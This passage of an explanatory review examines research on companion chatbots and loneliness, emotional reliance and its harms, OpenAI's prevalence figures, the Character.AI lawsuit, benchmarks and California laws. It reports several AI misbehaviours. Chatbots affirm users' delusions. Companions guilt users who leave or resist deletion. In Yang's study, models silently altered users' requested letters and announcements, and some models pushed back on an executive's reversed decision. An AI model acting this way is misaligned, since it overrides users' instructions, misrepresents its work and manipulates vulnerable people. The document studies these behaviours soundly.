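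People who thought Replika was more human also reported more positive effects. The mismatch argument suggests the opposite, because people who see a chatbot as human have more to be disappointed about. However, anthropomorphism did not predict scores on the separate questionnaire about social health, so the benefit may have been mainly a matter of perception. Participants who attributed mental qualities to the word games also tended to report larger effects from them, so part of the pattern may come from people who rate everything highly. Nobody randomised how human Replika seemed, so the mediation analysis can't establish that anthropomorphism caused any of these effects.

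Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika users had continued chatting. This is some evidence against the incentives view, if that view is that companion apps are unusually good at hooking ordinary people. The result is less informative about people who seek out a companion. Word games are also designed to bring players back every day.

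### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the largest of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

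But people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures, including loneliness, dependence on the chatbot and time spent socialising. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, though one averaged nearly 28. Guingrich and Graziano, who review the trial, point out that the links with heavier use were small.

The engaging voice had no detected effect, and Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warmth made no measurable difference to wellbeing after a month. Both results count against the claim that relational cues harm the average user within weeks. Neither trial had a randomly assigned group that used no chatbot. In an earlier version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

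The finding about heavy use is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not decide how much each person used the chatbot.

### Why heavy users can look lonelier even if chatbots help

A survey can find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier on average than other people, even if the chatbot has made each of them less lonely. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 are lonely and score 8 out of 10 for loneliness, while the other 80 score 3. Ten of the lonely people start talking to a chatbot for hours because they have nobody else, and eight of the others also become heavy users. If the chatbot lowers each heavy user's score by one point, the 18 heavy users will average about 4.8 and the remaining 82 people about 3.6.

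If a researcher had instead randomly assigned heavy chatbot use by tossing a coin for each of the 100 people, the assignment wouldn't have depended on who was lonely. Each group would have started with about ten lonely people and an average loneliness score of about 4. The chatbot would then have lowered its users' average to 3 while the others stayed at 4, so the benefit would have been visible.

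Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to type or talk to ChatGPT, but each participant decided how long to use it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the possibility that people who were already lonelier used it more. The adjustment can't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then became lonelier and used ChatGPT more.

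Adjusting for time spent can also bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups. The earlier version of the paper reported that people using voice were slightly less lonely than people using text who had spent a similar amount of time. But voice led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with four with text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen compared with a typical user of the engaging voice, and the two might differ in loneliness for reasons unrelated to the voice.

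When researchers can't assign people to use a chatbot, they can learn more by measuring the same people repeatedly. They can see whether loneliness rose before or after chatbot use did, and compare people with their earlier selves. But the order of events doesn't prove the cause. A grieving woman might start using a chatbot in March and be lonelier in July only because her friends stopped visiting in the months after the funeral.

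Randomized studies also have limits, because they measure what happens when people agree to use a chatbot chosen for them, usually for a few weeks. Researchers can't randomly assign people to fall in love with an AI companion and stay with it for two years.

### Severely lonely students over five months

One randomised study did last for months, and it also had the loneliest participants. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo recruited 120 Chinese college students with severe loneliness and divided them into two groups. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that one group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, which included sharing their feelings, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. The other group had the usual campus support, such as counselling services and mental health events.

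The Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. Its members also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations. These results are the best experimental evidence that isolated people gain the most from chatbot support, as its defenders would expect.

However, the study compared a structured programme with services that students could presumably ignore, so the regular activities may have helped more than Replika. Hedrih adds that the students probably knew which group was experimental and may have answered as they thought the researchers hoped. A comparison with an equally detailed plan for talking to another student would be much more informative. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the study of Sam, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely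 people.

### People with other support and people without it

A survey of Chinese vocational students suggests that isolated people may gain less from AI companionship. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social interaction in the following survey, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

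The direct benefit appeared only among students who started with strong support from family and friends. Hu suggests that these students can use an AI's advice to prepare to ask people for help, while students with little support have fewer people to ask. The direct benefit supports the defenders of AI companionship, but the other results suggest that comfort from a chatbot may not make it any easier to face people.

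These are predictions, not demonstrated effects. A student who is becoming anxious around people may start to value a chatbot more before a questionnaire fully captures the anxiety. Hu did not measure whether anyone had replaced people with AI. The survey also recruited whole classes without recording each student's class. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so the results are probably less certain than the published significance levels imply.

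A survey of older people found the opposite pattern. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* compared 168 people in Guangzhou who used AI for company with 259 who did not. Users were less lonely than non-users, and the gap was larger among people with weak social networks (1.6 points on a short loneliness scale) than among those with strong ones (0.7 points). Users who depended more on AI were lonelier than those who depended on it less.

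Everyone answered that survey only once, so selection could affect its results too, though in the other direction. Older people who try a chatbot for company may be more curious and outgoing than those who don't, and that might matter most among people with few contacts. The dependent users may have been lonelier before they came to depend on it. Trials in older adults can't yet resolve this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review that covers robots as well as chatbots, combined three randomised trials with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, a range that includes both an enormous benefit and serious harm.

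The amount of chatbot use may be a poor predictor of loneliness. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were all factors.

### A year in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

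Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others, and with a broader measure of social connection, which tends to change less from month to month. People who felt more isolated, or less connected, tended to use chatbots more four months later. Lonely people do seem to turn to chatbots, so there is evidence for the selection problem.

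In the other direction, when people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later, but their social connection did not fall significantly. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would not expect chatbots to reshape a person's whole self-image, so any effect should appear first in the more changeable measure, emotional isolation. That's reasonable, but emotional isolation was measured with a single question, which is noisy, and the analysis was exploratory. An effect that appears on only one of two measures is also more likely to be a fluke than one that appears on both.

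The researchers also asked about major events such as moving house, starting a relationship and breaking up. None of these predicted more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link. Gradually losing touch with old friends would be harder to detect. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in the two directions were small and similar in size. He advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more drawn to chatbots. Average social use also didn't rise over the year, as it might have if most users were becoming steadily more dependent.

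If chatbots do increase isolation, that is evidence against the idea that feeling heard is enough in the long run. But it wouldn't show that unmet expectations are the cause. Folk suspects that people talk to AI when they could have had a more rewarding conversation with a person. That could isolate them even if they never felt let down by the chatbot.

### Less time with other people

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off among users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion app. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured general wellbeing, of which loneliness is only a part. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, when more intensive use was associated with less time spent with others in person and lower wellbeing. Use at the start had no significant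 direct link with wellbeing a year later.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing mostly reflects less contact with people. The estimated effect through reduced contact is tiny, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower when use was one standard deviation more intensive. Because the researchers measured contact, current use and later wellbeing in the same survey, the figures would look the same if people who had become unhappy for some other reason had stopped going out and started talking to Character.AI more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey, so those who did may not be typical.

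If the explanation is right, the harm would come from time not spent with friends. That fits the incentives view better than the mismatch argument, because a product that prolongs conversations would take up more of that time. But a free companion run by a charity could also do this if people liked it enough.

Time with a chatbot doesn't always replace time with people. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and her colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used an AI to prepare for it, and the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared with the AI were more likely to have the conversation with the other person afterwards.

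## How often dependence turns into harm, and for whom

Suppose the woman whose mother died asks her chatbot every night whether she is right to be angry with her brother. She relies on it, but we can't tell from that alone whether it harms her. The conversations might calm her enough to phone him, or they might leave her less able to trust her own judgement or estranged from a brother she would otherwise have forgiven. Researchers who study averages can miss this difference, because a few people can be seriously harmed without changing the average much.

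### Fourteen ways to rely on a chatbot

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published a taxonomy that separates reliance from harm. It lists 14 reliance behaviours that a reader can spot in a user's messages, and 35 harms to the user, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life.

One of the behaviours is emotional deference, in which the user gives the chatbot real authority over a personal judgement, for instance by asking whether they are overthinking a worry about their partner. Another is an exclusivity claim, in which the user says the chatbot understands or supports them in a way no person does. Coders recorded a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. For example, they counted a user's misery if it arose because the chatbot seemed to have lost interest, but not if it was about losing a job.

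The researchers applied the taxonomy to chat histories that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. They excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, which left 114 from 110 people. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 turns. The table lists some of the behaviours.

| What the user did | Transcripts, out of 114 |
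|---|---|
| Treated the chatbot as a companion | 58 |
| Disclosed private matters | 35 |
| Trusted its personal advice | 22 |
| Depended on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Deferred to it about feelings or personal decisions | 13 |
| Got upset when it stepped out of its role | 8 |
| Claimed that it understood or helped as nobody else did | 5 |
| Said they needed other people less | 5 |
| Kept returning despite trying to stop | 1 |

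The 63% is not a rate of overreliance, because the two most common behaviours included in it are treating a companion app as a companion and telling it about one's life, which is roughly what the apps are for. Nguyen and colleagues agree that no single behaviour shows a problem. They define overreliance in terms of compulsion, exclusivity and lost autonomy, and the behaviours closest to that definition were much rarer. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the turns that showed reliance.

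Coders found harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%), most commonly negative emotions, distress and dependency. At least 60 of the 72 transcripts that showed reliance had no visible harm.

Some of the harms are debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, but a friend who led her to the same conclusion would probably have done her a favour. Transcripts also can't show that someone has stopped seeing friends unless they mention it, and half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had histories spanning a few hours or less. The 10.5% may therefore include trivial cases and miss serious ones. People who donate their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

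### Hurt by a chatbot, or hurt already

In several of the 12 cases, the chatbot failed to meet the user's expectations. A man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, and it asked him his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening, although it later gave him more practical advice. A woman complained that her companion no longer sent her poems and flowers, and said it didn't seem to care whether she came back. She also felt guilty for not spending more time with it, and credited it with keeping her alive.

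These cases are about as close as conversation records come to showing the last two steps of the mismatch argument, because the users said what they had expected and were hurt when they didn't get it. Other cases don't fit the argument. One user found a chatbot so comforting that they noticed for the first time how lonely they had been. Another became more distressed when her chatbot sensibly suggested a therapist, because she couldn't afford one.

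Reliance and harm often appeared together in these 12 transcripts, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Part of the overlap comes from the coding. The woman's remark that her companion no longer seemed to care is used as an example of both a reliance behaviour (distress about the bond) and a harm (distress). Similarly, "emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm.

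Someone's circumstances can lead them both to use a chatbot more and to feel more distressed. A person whose relationship is collapsing has more to confide and more to be upset about, whether they talk to a chatbot or a friend.

Differences in transcript length can also produce a correlation between reliance and harm, even if neither affects the other. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of showing reliance and, independently, a 0.1% chance of showing harm. A transcript of 20 messages would have an 18% chance of containing reliance and a 2% chance of containing harm. A transcript of 1,000 messages would almost certainly contain reliance and would have a 63% chance of containing harm. In a set that mixed transcripts of both lengths, harm would be far more common in those that contained reliance.

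Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their study design can't establish causes, and they call for studies that follow people over time. One of the researchers sits on an OpenAI expert council on wellbeing, though the conversations they studied came from other companies' products.

### Twenty thousand posts about Character.AI

Leaving out role-play misses some harm, because people can be hurt inside a story. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, describe a user acting out a scene with an unfaithful partner. When the character said the user just hadn't been enough for him, the user suddenly noticed they were crying.

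The study covers 22,374 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum, written between October 2022 and March 2025. A language model found emotional attachment in 4,432 of them, or about 20%. That figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked 400 posts by hand, they found 33 expressions of emotion where the model had found 74, and agreement between people and the model was weak (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If the model overcounted as much in the full set, the true share would be under 10%.

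The category also mixes outcomes we would want to separate. It includes a person whom Character.AI had helped through a very dark time, and another who was failing at school after using the app instead of working. A third was sobbing because the creator of a favourite character had deleted their own account, which also erased the user's stories. Users can therefore lose a companion because of a stranger's decision as well as a company's.

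A chatbot character told one user that he loved her and would find her in the real world. She wrote that this upset her because she knew it wasn't real but wished it were. She wasn't deceived, so her case doesn't fit the simplest version of the mismatch argument. The character's claim seems to have made her want something she already knew she couldn't have.

### What OpenAI has counted

Companion apps attract people who want a bond, so their users are a poor guide to the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of empathy, affection or support (affective cues), and surveyed more than 4,000 users. According to the summary OpenAI wrote with the MIT Media Lab, the vast majority of conversations contained no such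 cues. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these cues, and even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time.

A low share of emotional conversations can hide their concentration among a few people. If 1,000 people have ten conversations each and 1% of all the conversations are emotional, 100 people could have had one emotional conversation each, or ten people could have had only emotional conversations. The first case would worry few people, but the findings suggest that ChatGPT use is closer to the second.

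Fortune (2025) also reports that the heaviest users were the most likely to think of the chatbot as a friend or to believe it had humanlike emotions. This is again a correlation, and heavy use may not be the cause, since people who already see a chatbot as a friend have more reason to keep talking to it.

Personal use is more common than affective use. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because someone can ask what to say to a brother without showing any affection for the chatbot. But OpenAI's researchers also warned that the chatbot's relationship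 advice can inflame emotions, so people may be harmed without forming a bond with it.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to the newsletter Platformer. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the attachment group as people who seemed to have formed an unhealthy emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI counted signs in conversations but didn't diagnose anyone or measure what happened to them afterwards. These appear to be the latest such figures it has released.

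Signs this rare are hard to count accurately. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models could detect 12 of their 14 behaviours fairly well, but they tested the models on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 messages that show a behaviour and wrongly flags 10 of 400 that don't, so that 90% of its flags are right. In a million messages, of which 1,500 show the behaviour, the same detector would flag 1,350 correctly and about 25,000 wrongly. A company could use a much more accurate detector and still get a count made up largely of false flags. The count could also miss people who depend on a chatbot but never say so.

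OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. That figure measures what the model writes and doesn't show whether fewer people came to depend on the model.

### Who seems to be more at risk

People often name the same groups as vulnerable to harm: teenagers, people who are anxious about relationships, people with few other ties, and people who readily see machines as human. There is less evidence for each than these frequent mentions suggest.

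*Addicted, attached, or just delegating* reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of them one-time surveys. Only three measured emotional attachment to AI. One of these linked emotional dependence on ChatGPT with an anxious attachment style, a tendency to worry that other people will leave or don't care enough. Another linked dependence on a social chatbot with anthropomorphism. Loneliness was a factor in two of the three. Users who saw the chatbot as warm, sentient or trustworthy also tended to depend on it more, and those impressions come from both the product and the user.

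Anxious people might be at greater risk because they depend more on both people and chatbots, or because a given chatbot harms them more than it harms others. Surveys mostly provide evidence of greater dependence, but differences in harm matter more to anyone deciding whom to protect. The month-long British trial found no reliable sign that warm models affected some groups more than others. However, it didn't specifically recruit vulnerable people, so it may have included too few of those most at risk.

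The evidence on people with few other ties is also mixed, since the surveys of Chinese students and of older people in Guangzhou pointed in opposite directions. People in serious difficulty, though, seem especially likely to turn to AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

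Bad outcomes will therefore be more common among people who confide in chatbots, even if the chatbots have no effect. But isolation could also make a harmful chatbot more dangerous, because fewer people would notice something is wrong or disagree with what the chatbot says. One woman in Nguyen's study was sad to find herself confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else.

Three studies in the review found that younger people and men scored higher on problematic use, but these studies were mainly about compulsive use, not emotional dependence. "Younger" may also mean 19 rather than 14, because more than half of the review's 37 studies sampled university students. Nguyen and colleagues studied only adults. The Reddit posts by teenagers show that some feel guilt and grief over a chatbot, but not how many.

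If people learn what to expect of a relationship from the ones they have had, a chatbot could have more influence on someone who has had few. This is a plausible reason to worry about such people, but researchers haven't yet tested it.

Tests of products are easier to find. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas after extensive testing. Such tests are good evidence of how a chatbot responds to people posing as teenagers, but not of how often real teenagers come to harm. For now, the reasons for treating adolescents as a high-risk group are mostly caution and a small number of very serious cases.

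### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known of these cases concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. In October 2024 his mother sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, she alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrawn from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. In January 2026 news organisations reported that the parties had agreed to settle.

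A complaint is one side's account, written to persuade a court. But a lawsuit can produce evidence that researchers rarely get, because a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal documents. These could show what the chatbot said, what the company knew about the risks, and whether it could have acted. They could also show the order of events in far more detail than a survey can.

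It is much harder to show in a lawsuit that a death would not have happened without the chatbot. A civil jury decides whether a claim about one person is more likely true than not, based on the evidence the two sides choose to present. A researcher would want to compare many similar teenagers who did and didn't use a companion chatbot. Even a verdict for the family would not have shown how often chatbots cause such deaths.

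Because the case settled, no jury will weigh the evidence. Companies settle to avoid losing at trial or just to save the cost of one, so a settlement is poor evidence of whether the claim was strong or weak.

The allegations also fit more than one explanation of harm. If a boy gives up his other activities for a chatbot, losing them may harm him even if the chatbot never disappoints him. If a company designs a product to hold his attention, the incentives view applies. The mismatch argument would need evidence that he expected something from the chatbot, didn't get it, and was worse off as a result.

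More recent accounts describe a different danger. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* collects the stories of ChatGPT users who developed delusions, which can happen when a chatbot affirms grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Someone waiting for a promised soulmate has been let down, but the problem seems to have begun when the chatbot agreed with something false. A person could be drawn into a delusion about physics or money in the same way without caring about the chatbot at all, so we shouldn't count such cases as harm from attachment.

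Chatbot companies' records could best show how common severe cases are, but the companies may struggle to examine them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

### One user in 700, or more than a million people

When OpenAI released its estimates, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Platformer used OpenAI's percentages to calculate that 1.2 million of them had a potentially unhealthy bond with it. By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures. At the same rate, that would be about 1.5 million people, but the models have changed a good deal since the estimates and the rate may have too.

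About one ChatGPT user in 700 shows these signs in a given week. That rate can reasonably reassure someone who is weighing their own risk in deciding whether to use ChatGPT. But it amounts to as many people as live in a large city, which can reasonably alarm a public health official concerned with the total burden.

The weekly figure also leaves the yearly total very uncertain. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, and about 62 million if an entirely new group did so each week. The true number must lie somewhere between. A small number of people with a lasting bond would call for quite a different response from a very large number with a passing one.

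The 1.2 million figure is the number of people who expressed suicidal intent while using ChatGPT in a week. It doesn't measure how much harm the chatbot caused, because any 800 million people will include many who are in crisis for other reasons. The company still has a heavy responsibility, since what ChatGPT writes could make things better or worse for any of these 1.2 million people.

The randomised trials found no average harm from warm chatbots over a month, and the "dependency pattern" in the British trial fell well short of addiction. These findings give some support to the view that the risk is small, but the British trial had only about 2,000 participants. If they resembled ChatGPT's users, only about three would have shown heightened attachment in a given week. If a chatbot left one in a hundred such people seriously worse off, that would be 12,000 among 1.2 million such people,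 but a trial of that size would most likely include none of them.

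## Would reminders, plainer models or legal limits remove the problem?

The mismatch argument and its three rivals imply different remedies. If unmet expectations cause the harm, the company behind the grieving woman's chatbot should delete lines such as "I missed you" and "I'll always be here". If she benefits from feeling heard, the company can drop those lines but should keep the warmth, because a colder chatbot would comfort her less. If she already treats the chatbot as a fiction, telling her that it's a machine should change little. If product incentives are to blame, the main issue is whether the company earns more by keeping her chatting late at night. Lawmakers have mostly begun with reminders, which cost little and are easy to check.

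### Reminding people of what they know

One experiment on such notices studied political persuasion, so it bears only indirectly on companions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim of persuading them.

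The AI label made no meaningful difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it, and people felt about equally warm towards the chatbot either way. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing from the label. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Disclosing the instructions cut the rise in support to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about five points colder.

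Fictionalists would expect the label to have little effect. The effect of the instructions partly supports the incentives view, because people reacted to learning what the chatbot was for. A companion app's equivalent might be a notice that the company tunes the app's replies to prolong conversations. But these participants exchanged only a few messages with a campaign's chatbot, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might disregard either the label or such a notice.

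In the earlier experiments, an AI label made people feel less heard than those who believed a person had replied. Replika users already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder can't change their belief in the same way.

Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of guilt among Replika users, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that reminders could do harm. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding deepens closeness, so a reminder might strengthen the bond instead of weakening it. It might also distress people who are already sad that their companion isn't human, especially if they have nobody else. They warn that in the most extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal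 thoughts.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on research about attachment and disclosure, not on a trial of reminders. Their point about confiding seems weaker than their point about distress, because people may confide in something they know is a machine without confiding more each time they are reminded. The risk of distress is more plausible, and it poses a problem for fictionalists. A filmgoer would be irritated, not distressed, to hear that the characters are invented. Someone upset by a reminder probably knew the fact already but had managed not to think about it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose every reminder. They think reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and they want researchers to study when to send or pause them.

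The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that disclosure is probably not enough. It suggests that apps regularly prompt users to adjust the chatbot's personality, as players do in role-playing games, to remind them that somebody designed it. This might suit casual users, but the people in Pang's study who deleted their partners' personality instructions would probably object strongly.

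### How models reply to a declaration of love

A developer could instead change what the model says. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) created *INTIMA*, a benchmark, or standard test, of how models respond when users seek intimacy. They identified behaviours in 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI, such as naming the chatbot, professing love and preferring it to people, then had three language models write messages showing each one. In one of the 368 messages, a user says that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them.

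They sent the messages to four models from mid-2025, and a fifth model rated the replies. Traits such as flattery, humanlike feelings and attempts to keep the user talking counted as reinforcing companionship. Pointing the user towards other people, declining to be treated as a person and similar traits counted as maintaining boundaries. All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries.

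Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two commercial models, was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love and intimacy, but it set few boundaries when they said they were lonely or anxious. The other commercial model, OpenAI's o3-mini, set more boundaries with these vulnerable users. All four models explained their limits when a user said the model was growing or learning, so they were capable of setting boundaries.

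Kaffee and colleagues find it worrying that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Defenders of chatbot support could answer that a lonely person needs comfort more than a disclaimer. The benchmark counts "I'm really glad to hear" as reinforcing companionship, so a developer could improve a model's score by making it curt. The tested models readily gave relational cues, as the first step of the mismatch argument claims, but the results don't show which cues hurt anyone. Companies have since replaced these models.

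### The same message after a different history

INTIMA tests replies to single messages, but the grieving woman has been talking to her chatbot for months. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) kept the user's latest message constant and varied the conversation before it. A language model played the users, whose messages ranged from everyday facts to emotional vulnerability. Models could reply differently to the same disclosure depending on the earlier conversation, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. The differences depended on how much deep disclosure had built up, not on any single vulnerable moment. Most remained detectable, though smaller, after the user returned to lighter subjects. A model that does well on a test of single messages may therefore behave differently with someone who has told it a great deal.

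*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a related problem called relational schema lock-in. Baldwin's relational schemas are in people's minds, but Yang uses the term for a model's picture of a particular user and of how to help them. Lock-in occurs when this picture overrides the user's current instruction without permission. The model then responds according to what the user said or wanted earlier, though it isn't necessarily stuck in one role, such as friend or lover.

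To test this, Yang had six models talk through a personnel decision with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. After ten rounds, the executive reversed direction and asked for an email or announcement to carry out the new decision. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation and complied all 130 times. When the six models complied after a conversation, 71 of their 197 texts contained changes nobody had requested, mostly to soften the message.

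Such changes can be hard to notice. In a further experiment, 360 people asked an assistant to write a letter cancelling an investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent that letter. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still meant to cancel. The group's ratings of how likely the assistant was to question their decision were no higher than those from people whose assistant had done as they asked.

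These were business decisions within a single long conversation, so Yang treats the extension to stored memory as untested. The closest evidence on companions is Yang's collection of public reports, some of which describe companions invoking shared experiences when users tried to delete them. But a company that wanted to retain users could produce the same behaviour. If lock-in does occur in companions, a user who decides to depend less on her companion may need to do more than tell it so. The British trial's preliminary tests of written instructions suggested that tone may be easier to change than a decision.

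### Keeping the warmth and dropping the claims

Removing all warmth would probably make chatbots less effective at relieving loneliness at first, since a caring companion relieved it far more than a formal assistant did in De Freitas's 15-minute experiment. This disadvantage may not last, because people in the British trial came to like the relationship-avoiding models more and ended the month no lonelier than people with warm ones.

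*CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, tries to distinguish real support from a performance of warmth. Real support includes knowing when to challenge someone and when not to rush to a solution. Models made for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. This suggests that a companion could show less affection without becoming less supportive, but the result depends on how the benchmark defines support.

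*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends something similar for teenagers. Under its design guidance, a chatbot may give warm replies that suit the situation, as long as it is honest about not being human. It should not imply that it has needs the user must satisfy, or express jealousy or distress when the user leaves.

Two conversations in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that make leaving difficult, show that some remarks are easier than others to remove without loss to the user. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it had wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. A developer could delete that remark without making him feel any less heard. In the other, a woman worried that she would still be single at college. Her companion encouraged her to talk to people but added, "until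 then, you always have me." Critics want that kind of encouragement and object to the promise, but she seems to have found the promise comforting.

The developers' own policies are also meant to keep the warmth. OpenAI has discussed emotional reliance since at least the safety report for GPT-4o, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites as an example of a developer recognising that natural-sounding voices can increase the risk. In October 2025 the company added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section covers supporting users' ties with other people and avoiding language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it while helping that person find other support. Under the constitution,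 reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

Neither policy requires a cold model. Both mainly target the last step of the argument, where reliance turns into harm, and leave many of the cues in place. Anthropic's standard seems right in principle, but it is hard to apply during a conversation. The grieving woman might endorse her nightly talks when asked the next morning and regret them a year later. The INTIMA results predate both documents, so they can't show whether the policies work.

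### What the laws require

The governor approved California's main law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October 2025. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors, and by default must remind them at least every three hours during continued use. They must also have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

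The notices address the second step of the argument by trying to stop people from bringing human expectations to a machine. An adult who already knows Replika is an AI may never receive one, and a teenager who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night may never see the three-hour reminder. The crisis procedure addresses the last step and could help regardless of what caused the distress, but neither it nor the notices stop a companion from saying "I missed you".

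California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on their chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Session limits fit the incentives view best, since they restrict how much of a child's time a product can take. They could also help if the harm comes from spending less time with friends, whether or not the child expects anything from the chatbot.

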